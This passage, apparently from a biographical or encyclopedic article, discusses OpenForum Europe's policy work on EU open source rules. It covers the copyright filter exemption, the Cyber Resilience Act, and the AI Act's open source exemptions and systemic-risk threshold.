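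The charge of protectionism is harder to dismiss because, although the European Commission denies that sovereignty means isolation or protectionism, it wants "homegrown industrial capacity" and plans to favour European added value when public bodies buy cloud and AI services. Thébert reports that Lorenzani said at OFE's Dublin event that dependence was a problem only when it was excessive and involved few providers. Columbro supports sovereign tech funds but warns that "European only open source" would cut Europe off from work that others pay for.

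Maintenance funding is a poor way to protect European companies from American competitors, because an American company can use a repair that European taxpayers paid for as soon as it is public. The objection that such policies are protectionist applies much more to purchasing rules. The test Nummelin Carlberg proposed for these in Prague asked only how fast a customer can leave. SUSE's Van Leeuwen considers open source indispensable but also calls geographic location "a necessary condition for sovereignty", and he invited only companies with headquarters in Europe to sign SUSE's letter.

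## Open source exemptions in EU law, from copyright to the AI Act

Besides public money, OFE wants laws that do not treat people who only publish code as if they were selling a product. EU product laws give suppliers duties such as testing and documentation. A company can pay for that work out of its sales, but a volunteer who publishes code for free has no sales and often doesn't know who uses it. The usual remedy is an open source exemption, a clause that frees open source software from some or all of a law's duties. The duties then fall on whoever builds the code into a commercial product. GitHub's *How to get AI regulation right for open source* applies this argument to the AI Act, warning that the Act might regulate projects whose code others build on "as if they are commercial products".

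The hard part is deciding who deserves the exemption, because companies also publish code for free when it suits their business.

### Copyright filters and code-sharing platforms

OFE's best-documented campaign for an open source exemption concerned copyright. Article 13 of the Commission's proposal for a Copyright Directive would have made online platforms check all user uploads for possible infringement. According to GitHub's *EU wants to require platforms to filter uploaded content (including code)* (2018), the target was music and video, but the rule would also have applied to sites where programmers share code. Automatic filters work poorly on code because open source licences allow copying, so a match between two files is no sign of infringement.

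OFE and the Free Software Foundation Europe (FSFE) responded with a campaign called Save Code Share. FSFE's *EU Copyright Review* (2017) presented the open letter on 5 October 2017 and warned that filters could take down entire code repositories. More than 4,000 companies, organisations and individuals signed, according to OFE's *Open source ecosystem forgotten victim EU copyright reform*. The campaign asked lawmakers to "fundamentally rethink" Article 13. In a white paper, OFE and FSFE proposed redrafting it to fit the existing rules on when platforms are liable for what users upload.

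The filter rule stayed in the 2019 directive as Article 17, but with an exemption for code-sharing sites. The directive's *General Provisions* exclude "open source software-developing and-sharing platforms" from the services it covers. The same sentence applies "not-for-profit" to online encyclopedias and to educational and scientific repositories, but not to open source platforms. GitHub had asked for exactly this in the final talks, and the law firm Bristows gives GitHub as its example of an excluded platform.

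In *Engineers, Call Your Policy People!*, their FOSDEM talk, Nummelin Carlberg and Grzegorzewska (2020) called the campaign "successful". The campaigners got an exception for code, though they had wanted all of Article 13 rethought. OW2's *Rethink or delete Article 13 of the new EU Copyright Directive* lists Copyright for Creativity as a third organiser, and OW2, an open source organisation with its own code-hosting service, also joined. The campaign began before the first firm record of Nummelin Carlberg at OFE, so he probably did not start it. He and Grzegorzewska advised developers to get to know the policy staff at their own companies or to work with organisations that specialise in digital policy. They also used the talk to recruit developers for OFE's study of the economic impact of open source.

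### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) raised the same problem for security duties. The adopted law covers open source software only when someone supplies it in the course of a commercial activity, and it sets lighter duties for "stewards", such as foundations that support a project.

OFE followed the bill and later explained the law to companies. Its senior policy adviser Ciarán O'Riordan worked on both the CRA and the AI Act, according to FOSDEM (2025). OpenChain Project's *Webinar EU AI Act* (2024) lists three OFE briefings in spring 2024 for companies that manage open source in their supply chains, covering the CRA, the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive. In an interview as OFE's director, Nummelin Carlberg described the CRA as an example of how regulation follows once software becomes important to society. None of these sources shows that he or OFE influenced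 the law's wording.

### The draft AI exemption and the letter of April 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act did not mention open source. But Schranz (2023) points out in a master's thesis, *Open-Source AI and the Artificial Intelligence Act*, that the proposal's definition of providers included people who gave an AI system away for free. An unpaid developer of a high-risk system, such as one that assesses students or decides who gets a loan, would have needed a risk management system, extensive documentation and a formal check that the system complied with the law.

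The dispute soon centred on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and be built into many products. In 2022 the Parliament's legal affairs committee suggested exempting open source general-purpose AI until someone charged for it. The Council did not accept this, and its position covered general-purpose AI whether or not it was open source.

Open Future's *AI Act open source exemption* reproduces the draft that the Parliament was discussing on 23 March 2023. Under this draft, the Act would not apply to "free and open source AI components", meaning software, models and data, unless a provider supplied them as part of a system that was high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. Putting a component in an open repository would not count as placing it on the market, but charging for it or for technical support might. The draft justified the exemption with the €65–95 billion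 GDP estimate from the study that OFE had helped to write. The draft's last sentence excluded "fundamental general purpose AI models" from the exemption.

OFE was one of eight organisations that asked the Parliament to delete that sentence. The others were GitHub, Creative Commons, Wikimedia, Open Future, the model-sharing company Hugging Face and two non-profit research groups, EleutherAI and LAION. Open Future's *Open source community letter to the rapporteurs* (2023) dates their letter to 14 April. They accepted that the Act should apply to all commercially deployed systems and to high-risk ones, and called much of the draft "well-reasoned". They objected that it would also burden people who released general-purpose models for research without deploying them.

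Their main example was an EleutherAI project that had released 154 models for each of 16 architectures. If each model needed its own entry in an EU database, the project would need 2,464 entries, or "nearly 2500 registrations". That count is generous. EleutherAI's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a later coalition paper, explains that the project consisted of 16 language models, each saved at 154 points during training so that researchers could study how its behaviour developed. A regulator could reasonably have asked for only 16 registrations, which would still have been a nuisance for a small non-profit but makes a much weaker example.

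The Parliament did not delete the sentence, and the text it adopted in June 2023 still left general-purpose models outside the exemption. Stability AI's *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act* complained that the text would treat all models the same way.

OFE did not sign the coalition paper that followed. Open Future's *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* (2023) dates it to 26 July and names six organisations, all of which had signed the April letter. The other two April signatories, OFE and Wikimedia, did not join them, for reasons that are not publicly known. The six now asked for "proportional requirements" for large models, with separate treatment for open source development. This was closer to the final law than the April request, but it cannot be counted as OFE's position.

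### What the EU adopted

The best-known exemption in the AI Act, Article 2(12), has little effect. It exempts open source AI systems from the Act unless they are high-risk, prohibited or subject to transparency duties. Osborne (2025) points out in *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* that the exempted systems pose minimal or no risk and have no duties under the Act anyway.

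Articles 53(2) and 54(6), on general-purpose models, matter more. According to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), to qualify under Article 53(2) a developer must use a free and open source licence and publish the model's weights (the numbers set during training) and information on its architecture and use. The exemptions don't apply to models with "systemic risk", which include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Commission can add others that it considers equally capable.

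| Duty | Open source model | Open source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | Exempt | Applies |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Exempt | Applies |
| Appoint an EU representative (non-EU developers) | Exempt | Applies |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Applies | Applies |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Applies | Applies |
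| Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the model | Not required | Applies |

Article 25(4) separately exempts developers of open source tools from having to supply documentation to companies that build those tools into high-risk systems. Developers who charge for their components or otherwise make money from them should not benefit from the exemptions, though using an open repository alone does not count as making money.

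The signatories of the April letter had asked for the Act to exclude non-commercial general-purpose models altogether. They instead got relief from three duties for models below the systemic-risk limit. The mass registrations did not happen, as Osborne's list of duties for general-purpose models does not include registration in an EU database.

It is hard to credit any one group with this result. Jordan Maris worked on the Act as a parliamentary staffer and later joined the Open Source Initiative (OSI). In the forum discussion of OSI's *Ensuring Open Source AI thrives under the EU's new AI rules*, he wrote that he "was responsible for creating an exemption" for open source AI. Nummelin Carlberg makes no comparable claim, though his biography refers to the AI Act in general terms.

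According to Kazeeva's *Perspectives for Open Source AI* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a 2026 amendment to the AI Act, postponed deadlines from August 2026 to 2027 and 2028. Its only documented effect on open source developers is to give them more time if they build high-risk systems, which the exemption does not cover. The duties for general-purpose models had already taken effect in August 2025.

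### The Code of Practice

Developers of general-purpose models can show they comply with the Act by following a voluntary Code of Practice. The first two drafts contained two requirements that open source projects could not have met, according to OpenForum Europe's *Understanding the AI Act & Open Source* (2025). Both would have made developers restrict how people used their models, but an open source licence has to allow any use.

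The third draft, published in March 2025, fixed both problems. A developer could now answer "none exists" when asked for an acceptable use policy, and a copyright measure that would have required use restrictions no longer applied to open source models. OFE welcomed the changes without claiming credit for them. The Open Source Initiative says it raised the problem after the first draft, saw no improvement in the second and then wrote to the chairs with "like-minded organizations". It does not name them, so it is unclear whether OFE was involved. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the final version to 10 July.

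### What counts as open source AI

An exemption for open source AI gives companies a reason to call their models open source. In a letter that the Open Source Initiative published as *Mislabelling of Open Source AI and consequences for enforcement* (2025), 31 members of the European Parliament accused "a handful of very large AI companies" of doing so. They singled out Meta, whose Llama licence prohibited using the models to train other AI systems and required very successful users to negotiate a special licence. They asked the Commission to make clear that such models do not qualify for the exemption. The signatories included Brando Benifei, Sergey Lagodinsky and Axel Voss, three of the four members OFE and its allies had written to two years earlier.

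OpenForum Europe (OFE) argued in its *OFE statement on the release of OSI Open Source AI Definition 1.0* that open source "is not a gradient, it is a binary", meaning that users either have the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system or they do not. OSI's definition, released in October 2024, also requires enough information about the training data for people to understand the model. OFE thought this sensible because a person cannot read a model as they can read source code.

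BLOOM, a language model that the signatories of the 2023 letter mentioned as an open collaboration, also fails this test. More than 1,200 researchers developed it, and it was released under a "Responsible AI License" that forbids certain uses. The developers' motive was different from Meta's, but motives don't affect the result of a yes-or-no test.

Other critics think OSI's definition is too lenient. In the forum discussion, one complained that OSI had weakened it by asking only for information about the training data. Maris replied that publishing the data itself could conflict with privacy and copyright law. He added that if OSI had waited, one or two large companies would have defined open source AI, and publishing the weights would have been enough to qualify. The critic still saw "a lot of wiggle room" for companies acting in bad faith.

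The AI Act has no binding definition, only a description of open source licences in its recitals, the explanatory text before the articles. In his presentation *Why Europe needs the OSAID*, Maris, who says he created the exemption, calls it "imprecise" and says companies have exploited it. Kazeeva thinks the definition may be missing because lawmakers added the exemption late in the process. That is probably not the whole explanation, since a detailed draft existed nine months before the final deal. She also considers the exemption so narrow that it discourages open source work in Europe. She presented these criticisms at OFE's own 2024 symposium.

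Better wording would solve only part of the problem. Cerqueira Da Costa (2026) argues in *Free, Open, and Untouchable* that developers declare their own compliance and regulators cannot check it. This is less of a concern for the largest models, because models above the systemic-risk limit get no exemption for being labelled open source.

### Scrutiny and irreversible release

Supporters of open models argue that outsiders can examine them. The coalition paper of July 2023 gives the example of Lensa, an app that turns photographs into flattering portraits. A reporter found that it produced sexualised images of women. Its image generator was trained on a public LAION dataset, so the reporter could search the data and find pictures that contributed to the problem. That search depended on access to the data itself, but the AI Act requires only a summary.

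The main argument against an exemption is that a developer cannot take back a model once it is released. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* points out that users can cheaply remove the safeguards from a downloaded model, and that thousands of models altered this way already circulate on Hugging Face. It puts open models only about three months behind the best closed ones on average, so they could soon give attackers much the same help.

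Kazeeva cites a reply in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA compares the dispute to earlier ones about publishing security tools. Most experts came to think that openness helped defenders more than attackers, who would often have obtained the tools anyway. The comparison is useful because published code, like a published model, cannot be recalled. It is less reassuring for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, because defenders may not be able to respond as quickly as they can fix a program.

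The systemic-risk limit is a reasonable compromise and makes the adopted law better on this point than the April 2023 proposal. Under that proposal, even a very powerful model could have stayed outside the Act if a non-profit released it for free. The signatories said that the risks of general-purpose AI "warrant careful regulatory scrutiny", but they expected the rules for commercial and high-risk uses to provide it. The limit still has weaknesses. It relies on computing power, an imperfect measure of danger, and developers can hardly correct a fault in copies that other people already run.

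The Centre for Future Generations wants "tiered release standards", under which developers of more capable models would have to provide stronger evidence of safety before releasing them. These standards are compatible with OFE's yes-or-no test, which is for deciding whether a model counts as open source, not whether it is safe to publish.

Exemptions can also shift work to smaller companies. A policy brief presented in Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk* argued against exempting the original developers of general-purpose AI, whether open or closed. Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face, a company that signed the April letter, co-wrote the brief. Schranz found that supporters of regulation had a related worry, that companies building on an exempt model would depend on its developer's goodwill for the information they need to comply. Article 53(2) lifts the duty to provide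 this information. The loss is small when a model is well documented, but the members of Parliament warned in 2025 that some companies were withholding details of their code and training data.

### The community and Big Tech

Supporters of exemptions often contrast a community of volunteers and researchers with large technology companies. Schranz concludes that this contrast "does not reflect the reality". Her thesis covers only a small sample of public statements, but the list of signatories supports her conclusion. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, had lobbied the Council over the rules for general-purpose AI in 2022, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models.

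The coalition paper, by contrast, reported that individuals owned nine of the 20 most popular generative AI projects on GitHub at the time, academic organisations and start-ups owned another nine, and large technology companies owned two. But popular projects are often tools built around a model, and training a large model costs far more than building such a tool. EleutherAI itself relied on grants of computing power. An exemption can therefore help both volunteers and large companies. This is a reason to base it on what a developer publishes and how powerful the model is, as the AI Act partly does, rather than on who the developer is.

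### Nummelin Carlberg's own views on AI

Nummelin Carlberg has made no known public statement about the risks of AI. His documented talks and interviews are about copyright, the economics of open source, maintenance and digital sovereignty. O'Riordan gave OFE's briefing on the AI Act in May 2024 and spoke on a 2025 FOSDEM panel about when an AI system is free or open. OFE published its statement on the definition and its article on the Code of Practice under its own name.

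He was OFE's executive director when it signed the April 2023 letter, so he presumably approved the request. His approval would not show how dangerous he thinks powerful models are, or whether he would accept the systemic-risk limit. The Open Source Initiative's *Open letter* (2025) later asked European leaders for public money, computing power and data for open source AI. APELL, whose board he sits on, signed it, but OFE did not.
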